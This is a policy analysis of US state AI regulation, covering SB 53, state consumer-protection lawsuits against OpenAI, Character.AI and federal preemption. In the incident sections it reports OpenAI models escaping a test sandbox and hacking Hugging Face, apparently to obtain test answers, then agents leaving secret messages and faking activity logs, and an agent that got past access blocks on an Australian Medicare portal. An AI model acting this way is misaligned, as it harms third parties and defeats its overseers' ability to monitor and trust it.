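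The maximum penalty for each violation is often small. It is $2,500 under California's unfair competition law and, according to Smalley (2026) in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, $10,000 in Texas. But the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A false safety claim on a website would carry a maximum penalty of $10,000 if a Texas court treated it as one violation, but $1 billion if the court counted a separate violation for each of 100,000 Texan subscribers.

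New Mexico's case against Meta shows how large the total penalty can become. A jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for telling the public its platforms were safe for children, which the state argued Meta knew was false. That equals 75,000 violations at New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 per willful violation. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By comparison, SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

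Courts can also issue injunctions, but many cases end in settlements in which the company accepts duties that no legislature has imposed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of a settlement worth up to $18 billion. A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

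### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had been investigating ChatGPT's part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the investigation grew to include a homicide at the University of South Florida. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources. In June 2026 Uthmeier sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

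Florida and OpenAI first fought over which court should hear the case. By July it was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida was asking for its return to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). OpenAI wanted to keep the case, which includes a public nuisance claim, away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If other judges do the same, the attorneys general will be able to try these cases before local juries.

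On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting the product's safety (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The state's evidence included the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. Altman had publicly favored slowing AI down, and Florida's lawyers used this against OpenAI, writing that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion also raised the possibility of human extinction (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026).

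The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. If it granted the whole request, one state judge would impose a stronger control on frontier development than any in the California, New York or Illinois statutes. That is a reason to expect the judge to grant less. Courts routinely order companies to stop making false claims, but an order from Highlands County, Florida, that halted research in San Francisco would invite the same objections about out-of-state effects that developers could raise against SB 53.

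### The states that followed

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They used the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas followed on October 23 and California in November.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Attorney general's party | Notable feature |
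|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | Republican | Request to halt new models without independent guardrails |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | Republican | Separate suits with shared lawyers and text |
| Arizona | October 14 | Democrat | A claim that OpenAI hid hacking by its agents |
| Texas | October 23 | Republican | Request for a court-appointed expert to approve new models |
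| California | November | Democrat | A claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance |

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people ChatGPT was safe without good grounds. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions and suicide, helped people plan violence, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Several states added claims under other laws. Arkansas, for instance, alleges negligence and defective design, and Montana relies partly on its privacy statute.

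The suits also address dangers closer to those the frontier laws cover. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." The states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge would have trouble enforcing such an order because researchers have no agreed way to show that a model is aligned.

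Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, sorts the allegations in Arizona's complaint against OpenAI into five groups. Four cover matters such as age ratings, design that makes users dependent, and unlicensed professional advice. Only the fifth accuses the company of failing to secure its test environments and concealing the hacking that resulted.

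California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms the community, and states have used it against opioid makers. The doctrine does not depend on SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

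### Character.AI

States and families had already taken legal action against Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented companions. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the company in Florida in October 2024, and other families followed. Character.AI and Google, a close business partner, agreed to settle several of these cases in January 2026. The same month, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws, alleging that it had exposed children to harm.

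Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but it can stop the state from collecting the money it wins. A large penalty therefore deters a failing company less than it deters a company like Meta.

The bankruptcy also gave attorneys general another way to intervene. They had no AI statute covering the sale of intimate conversations, but they could argue against it before the bankruptcy judge. TechSpot reported in November that 42 of them had objected to the company's plan to sell its users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said users' data would move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

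### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

Attorneys general also supervise charities, and in 2025 two of them used that power to influence how OpenAI is run. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It wanted to restructure its business so that it could raise money more easily, which meant dealing with Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan, but they obtained conditions:

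- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including stopping a model's release.
- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

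Bonta also said OpenAI had committed to stay in California, which reduces the risk that one of the largest developers will move out of the state's practical reach.

The power to stop a release goes beyond anything in the frontier laws, but OpenAI's own committee holds it. The conditions also did not prevent the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which happened during a test rather than after a release. Other states cannot easily copy the arrangement. OpenAI needed the two officials' cooperation because it was converting charitable assets, and a developer that has always been an ordinary company would not need it.

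### How Congress could still reach these laws

Bills to preempt state AI laws usually exempt laws that apply to every business, as both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would. Without such an exemption, a company could be free to lie about a chatbot but not about other products. General consumer law is therefore more likely than SB 53 to remain in force if Congress preempts state AI laws.

However, Congress has blocked some state enforcement of general consumer protection laws before. In 1978 it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline prices, routes or services, so that they could not undo deregulation. When attorneys general later tried to apply their general deception laws to misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court ruled in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the federal statute prevented it. The statute had no exception broad enough to allow this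 use of general consumer laws. A short AI bill with equally broad wording could have the same effect, even if most members of Congress thought it would block only state AI statutes.

A savings clause might also protect a state's right to sue but not every remedy the state seeks. If a court ordered a developer to get an expert's approval before training a new model, the developer could argue that the state was regulating AI development through a lawsuit. An order to correct a false advertisement would be much safer from that challenge. Congress could also write a safe harbor that protected companies from liability for deception if they followed federal disclosure rules. A safe harbor tied to weak rules would have the same drawback as a federal ceiling.

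### The attorneys general who sued

Nine of the 11 attorneys general in the table are Republicans. They sued a leading AI company while a Republican president was telling his agencies to challenge state AI laws. Iowa led an August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and all 15 states involved also had Republican attorneys general. New York leads another investigation of OpenAI that involves 42 states, so it must include attorneys general from both parties.

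This makes consumer law a more durable hedge than the frontier laws, which only Democratic-led states have enacted. If a Democratic president dropped federal safeguards, Republican attorneys general would still have a partisan reason to act, and Democratic ones have now shown that they will sue too. But the Republicans' interest may be mostly in children's safety, which is popular in both parties. An attorney general who sues over a teenager's death might not sue over poor security for model weights.

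These suits also have not faced a federal government that wanted to stop them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long, on the day the eight states sued. The states were therefore adding to federal enforcement rather than replacing it.

An attorney general also chooses whom to sue, which makes this form of protection uneven. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, Texas's attorney general, was in a close Senate race when he filed the suit, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was helping to fund his campaign. This gives OpenAI a reason to call the case political, though it does not make the claims wrong. All of the suits in the table are against one developer, whereas SB 53 imposes the same duties on every large frontier developer. OpenAI replied to Texas that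 rules should apply "to the entire AI industry - not just one company."

Officials can also abandon a case they inherit. Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking another term, so in January 2027 the Texas suit will pass to a successor, who could settle it for a small sum. OpenAI would still face these claims in ten other states unless officials there did the same.

### What consumer law can miss

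Most consumer cases begin after people have been hurt. Florida's motion is meant to prevent harm, but it relies on a long record of past incidents. The process is also slow. Attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

Consumer law does not require a developer to warn the government about a danger such as stolen model weights. The developer might be liable if it had assured customers that the weights were secure, but the state would first have to learn about the theft. Consumer law is also hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody has bought it.

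Like SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, the law on deception gives companies a reason to promise less. States can partly make up for this with unfairness claims, but they would then have to prove that the product caused substantial injury, which is difficult before an accident, especially for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. A widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the Florida State shooting has already opposed this argument in a private suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has also argued that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

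Courts have only begun to answer these questions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to hold, at that early stage of Garcia's case against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the point.

Another possible defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. For example, it protects a website when a user writes something defamatory in a comment. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the answer, but a company might still invoke it when the model mostly repeats text from another source.

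Neither defense helps much against a claim about the company's own advertising, because misleading commercial speech is unprotected and a company's statement about its safety testing is not somebody else's post. The states therefore have a stronger case against OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT than against ChatGPT's responses to users. New Mexico took the same approach in its case against Meta.

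### When a safety framework is false

No court appears to have decided whether a false statement in a published safety framework is deceptive under general consumer law. A developer would probably argue that it wrote the framework for regulators and experts, and that ordinary customers never read it.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let a resident sue Nike over press releases and letters defending the treatment of workers in its overseas factories. The court treated these statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business that could influence buyers. A hospital choosing an AI model might care about the developer's security tests at least as much as Nike's customers cared about factory conditions. Courts in other states need not follow *Kasky*, and a developer could also argue that the law forced it to publish the framework,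 whereas Nike issued its press releases voluntarily.

The wording would matter too. These invented statements show where a state would have a good case:

| Statement | Would it be deceptive if untrue? |
|---|---|
| "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release." | Very likely, because it is a specific claim about a past event |
| "We test every new model in this way." | Likely, if the company had already stopped doing so |
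| "We consider the remaining risk low." | Only if the company did not believe it or hid results that contradicted it |
| "Safety comes first." | Probably not, because it is too vague to prove false |

Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated breaking a promise in a company's own privacy policy as deception, and state attorneys general have brought similar cases. Applying this approach to an AI company's broken safety promises would be a small extension.

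A deception suit could extend the benefits of California's law to states that have no frontier AI law. Suppose a developer publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it, claims to test every model for biological risks, and skips the test on a model it sells in Nebraska. Nebraska's attorney general could sue for deception without any AI statute. If Congress preempted SB 53 or a court struck it down, Nebraska would still have its consumer protection law, but the developer could take down the framework, leaving the attorney general fewer claims to challenge as deceptive.

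The October suits may provide an early test. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, in part through its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If a court accepts that a broken research pledge can mislead ChatGPT's customers, a developer will find it hard to argue that customers can't be misled by a false claim about testing the product itself.

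## Whether state law can do the work of federal oversight

Consumer lawsuits mostly follow an injury, whereas federal testers try to find a model's dangerous capabilities before its release. No state tests frontier models. But state laws protect some whistleblowers and require developers to report some incidents, and no federal AI statute does either. A state law can therefore be a fair backup for one federal safeguard without backing up another at all.

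### What Washington does now

Federal review of frontier models, including CAISI's tests, depends on developers' consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that technical expertise is concentrated at CAISI.

In the order he signed on June 2, 2026, Trump added a wider review and asked developers to submit certain cutting-edge models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but held back. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that technology leaders had called him beforehand, and that the final order requires no license, permit or clearance for a new model.

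Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme, and the White House finished it that month. The order also promises state and local authorities more access to AI tools for cyber defense, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October, companies had begun to adopt a separate self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out.

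Suppose federal testers find on the twentieth day that a model gives workable help with making a nerve agent. The June order does not let them delay the release, but they can warn the developer while there is still time to fix the model, and other officials can look for another legal power that applies. A state might learn of the problem only on the day of release, from a transparency report in which the developer has redacted the important details.

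### The functions compared

| Function | Federal government | California, New York and Illinois | Could the states fill in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and tests | Compulsory under Biden's order, voluntary now | Release reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but nothing on planned training runs | Partly |
| Expert testing of models | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | None by state staff | Not now |
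| Classified threat information | Intelligence agencies collect it and control access | California has a cyber threat center | Hardly |
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department | None | No |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Export controls can block some users, but no general shutdown law | None in the frontier laws | Not now |
| Incident reports | No general duty for AI developers | Compulsory, with a narrow definition | They already do more |
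| Whistleblower protection | No AI statute | California and Illinois | They already do more |

California's Office of Emergency Services runs the state's cyber threat center and oversees its threat assessment system. Its staff can warn a water utility about an attack, but to judge whether a model has given correct instructions for a nuclear weapon, they would need to know the correct instructions, and much of that knowledge is classified. State officials can hold security clearances, but federal agencies grant them and decide what to share. An administration that lost interest in AI safety could stop testing models and stop briefing the states at the same time.

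The states have no substitute for chip controls either, since the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade. The federal government's own power to stop a model has gaps. The export controls it used on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are poorly suited to stopping a model that endangers Americans at home. After the Hugging Face hack, members of both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Congress has not passed it.

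States are furthest ahead on whistleblower protection. Under California's SB 53, an employee can ask a court for an injunction and recover attorney's fees, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. However, late amendments removed contractors from the act's protection, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A contractor hired by a developer to test a model for biological risks therefore can't rely on the act, even though they may see the same things as an employee who can.

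The earlier insurance example assumed that a state law replaces 40 percent of the protection lost when federal safeguards end. That figure might be fair for the reporting duty Trump revoked in 2025, but it is too high for testing. If reporting and testing each supplied half of the federal protection, and state law replaced 40 percent of the reporting half and none of the testing half, it would replace 20 percent overall. Expected protection in the example would then fall from 0.66 to 0.58, the same drop as if the state law's chance of survival had halved.

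### Staff and money in California

Newsom's proposed 2026–27 budget requested $618,000 and two positions, out of 1,914 at Cal OES, to carry out SB 53. The two employees would run the channels for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The same proposal requested $668,000 and three positions to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

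The California Department of Justice would get eight more positions and $2.2 million. An estimate for an earlier version of the bill, in a California Legislature analysis, listed eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and money for outside consultants. That is a reasonable team for suing a company, but it would probably need the consultants to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

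California's two requests come to about $2.8 million. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, about 35 times as much, and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Neither sum was final. The state Senate subcommittee's staff recommended in March that the subcommittee leave California's requests open, and Congress has not enacted the draft. The money would also fund different work, since California would be reading reports, which costs far less than the model testing CAISI would do.

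State oversight needs expert staff as well as money. California can hire people who understand frontier models, but it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, had one writer who has since joined Cal OES, another who has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser who has gone to OpenAI. New York did not hire the first full-time employee for its own office, DIGIT, until 2026.

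### The first year of frameworks

Before SB 53, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic regularly issued safety reports but sometimes fell behind on their promises, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* notes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are, is now enforceable in California.

Compliance across the whole industry is harder to judge because outsiders have no official California list of large developers to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

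The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July. SB 53 makes it easier to see when a company weakens or drops such a promise, but does not prevent the company from doing so.

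In *Trust but Verify*, published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make. They judge the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. A modest first year is not a failure by that standard, but such a law is a weak replacement for a federal safeguard that is already gone.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

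The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

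OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests. The company told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

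Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, also reports two admissions that complicate this defense. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

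The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December. A developer that writes its own rules and then interprets them after a complaint has a large advantage over the state, though OpenAI may be right about what it meant. California would have to show either that OpenAI's reading was wrong or that the model was more autonomous than OpenAI believed. To show the latter, it would need experts to run their own tests. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could at least ask the company about this every year.

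### What happened after the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment while the company was measuring how well they could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the environment to the outside, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

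The official's view is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer's monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not false logs, so California could argue that the deception was reportable. It would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

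METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI let them see. Their review covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to judge how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records and received little.

State investigators had more power. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling the state, among other things. Four months from disclosure to lawsuit is fast for a state, but a developer can release a new model in that time.

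According to SB 53's findings, timely incident reports are "essential" for authorities to learn of emerging risks promptly, but in this case California officials could have learned of the risk from newspapers.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm from AI, Australian officials found that the agent had opened public and nonpublic files and written files to an internal server. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

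Only California's law, SB 53, was in force, and the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident under it. The agent did not take model weights or cause anything close to a catastrophe. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The exception for tests would not help OpenAI, because the agent was doing research rather than taking a test. But the law covers only deception that defeats the developer's own controls or monitoring, and the agent got around the Australian government's controls. If it had also hidden its actions from OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company would have had to report it.

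New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably not count there either, in which case their shorter deadlines would not apply. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI had noticed it the day it happened, the report would have been due by June 21 under the 72-hour rule and by July 3 under California's rule, whereas Australia waited at least ten weeks.

Even then, the report would have gone to state officials in California, New York or Illinois. None of the three laws requires a developer or a state to tell a foreign government that an AI agent has entered its computers, and the states have no embassy in Australia through which to do so. A federal agency could more easily contact a close ally, but it too would first have to learn of the breach. The June federal draft might have helped with that because it did not require actual harm.

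### What the law changed and what it did not

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from companies' voluntary disclosures. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and Meta later disclosed incidents of its own. Other developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. SB 53 does not settle which is true, because it usually does not require developers to report an escape that injures nobody.

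Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, a group such as the Midas Project could only embarrass a company such as OpenAI for breaking its word, but now it can ask the attorney general to seek a fine. The law also requires companies to give the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models, and it protects employees who report concerns. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can yet say whether the summaries or the employee reports have revealed anything important.

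### California's attempt to get closer

The hacks persuaded California's leaders that disclosure was not enough. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom's September order on outside verification also asked agencies how to require a kill switch and make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Such a reporting rule would probably cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents.

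The agencies responded on November 18, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They recommend that the state set its own minimum standards, that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Rob Reich of Stanford, one of four experts who advised on the plan, had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

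None of these proposals is law, and Newsom leaves office in January, but they have other supporters. Bauer-Kahan has promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the new session, and Anthropic has told Newsom that courts should be able to block models that pose severe risks (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). OpenAI wants the state to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

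If the legislature passed the whole plan, California would have stronger formal powers over frontier models than the federal government has now, but it would also need people able to use them. If an outside tester reported that a model was copying itself to other computers, and the developer insisted that the tester had misread the logs, state officials would have to decide within hours whether to shut down a product that millions of people use. Two employees who process reports could not responsibly make that decision, and a needless shutdown would give opponents of state regulation a strong example.

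Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition, because the federal government is better placed to regulate AI. He wants a federal AI Safety Institute with regulatory power. He is probably right that the federal government has more expertise, but his argument assumes it is willing to use that expertise, and state laws are a hedge against the years when it is not.

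### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful figures CAISI has not disclosed are how many models it has tested before release and how often developers then delayed or changed one. With those figures, states would know how much protection they would have to replace if federal testing ended. If the tests have never changed a release, losing them would matter less than their supporters fear.

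California could publish how many incident reports it has received, what types they were, and what officials did with them. Its first yearly summary, due in January 2027, may include some of this information. A count of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents developers had examined and decided not to report.

Outsiders can already do part of the work by comparing each developer's current framework with its version from before September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. More specific promises would suggest that the threat of enforcement improved them, while vaguer ones would suggest that companies were protecting themselves from enforcement. OpenAI's own timeline would settle whether a wider duty to report would have helped in the Medicare breach. If the company knew in June and waited until September to tell Australia, the duty would have saved weeks. If it found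 out only in September, its monitoring failed, and no reporting deadline would have helped.

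## How state rules fared after federal reversals in other fields

States have stepped in after federal reversals before, with mixed results. California's net neutrality law outlived the federal rule it copied. Some of the state's car emission rules need federal permission, which has been granted and withdrawn as the party in the White House changed. State laws against abusive mortgages remained in effect after 2004, but a federal agency exempted national banks from them.

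### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking websites, slowing some traffic, or taking payment to favor some traffic. To adopt such rules in 2015, the FCC had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service, because the Communications Act gives the agency broad power over those services and very little over "information services". In December 2017, under Trump, the commission voted to move broadband back to the information category and repeal the rules. It also declared that states could not adopt requirements "inconsistent with the federal deregulatory approach".

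California passed its own net neutrality law, SB 822, in 2018, even though the FCC had barred states from doing so. The law copied most of the repealed federal rules but applied them only to service for customers in California. Industry groups and the federal government both sued.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit let the FCC reclassify broadband but struck down its ban on state net neutrality rules. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to SB 822 in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The providers argued that the state law conflicted with a federal policy of leaving broadband alone. The court answered that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority." By reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up its power to write net neutrality rules and therefore its power to stop states from writing them.

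*Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978) supported the providers. The Secretary of Transportation could have banned large oil tankers from Puget Sound but chose not to, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not ban them either. A federal decision not to regulate can therefore block state law, but only if the agency had the power to regulate. The providers also pointed out that the FCC had kept a rule requiring them to disclose blocking and throttling, but the Ninth Circuit did not accept that this rule blocked stricter state law.

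The decision upheld only the refusal of a preliminary injunction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the decision binds courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit may find it persuasive.

The FCC restored the federal net neutrality rules in April 2024, under Biden. The Sixth Circuit paused them that August and struck them down on January 2, 2025. *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules* (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025) explains that the ruling applied *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. State laws stayed in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. The law firm Perkins Coie thinks any new federal rule would need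 clear authority from Congress, and that the California and Washington laws influence what providers do nationwide. New America's *Sixth Circuit Net Neutrality Ruling Weakens Consumers Protections, Undermines Telecommunications Law*, a statement from supporters of the federal rules, called California's law "a backstop against the worst abuses".

SB 822 was a much better hedge in 2025 than in 2018. California held off enforcing it during the first lawsuits, and the trial judge allowed enforcement only after Trump had left office. For more than two years, Californians had neither the federal rules nor an enforceable state version. When a court struck down the restored federal rules in 2025, the state law was already in force. SB 53 is now in that stronger position, since it has been in force for almost a year without a court challenge.

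### Car emissions

Congress barred states from setting their own emission limits for new vehicles in 1967 because it feared what a court later called an "anarchic patchwork" of programs. It made an exception for California, which had begun regulating a decade earlier. California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for its standards, and the EPA can refuse only on limited grounds, for example if the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt standards identical to California's.

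This arrangement lasted for half a century. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia counted more than 100 waivers and only one full refusal. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that states following its standards account for 39.7 percent of new car and light truck registrations nationwide.

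In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the waiver that allowed California's greenhouse gas limits and electric-car requirements. The EPA reinstated it in 2022, more than a year after Biden took office. The California Attorney General says this waiver and others let the state tackle its severe air pollution.

Trump's second administration used a method that is harder to reverse. In February 2025 the EPA relabeled three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress. One would have let California end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks and heavy-duty engines. As rules, they could fall under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets the Senate reject new agency rules without a filibuster. Congress's auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act did not apply to these waivers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's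 *California v. United States*.

The Senate went ahead and voted 51–44 to cancel the car waiver, Streetsblog SF's *See You in Court* (2025) reported. Trump signed all three repeals on June 12, 2025. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. A Democratic president therefore could not simply restore these waivers the way Biden's EPA did in 2022.

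The courts have not settled whether any of this was lawful:

- **The 2025 repeal:** California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed it. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Atkins (2026), in *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*. In July the Ninth Circuit let three groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case, which was still pending in November.
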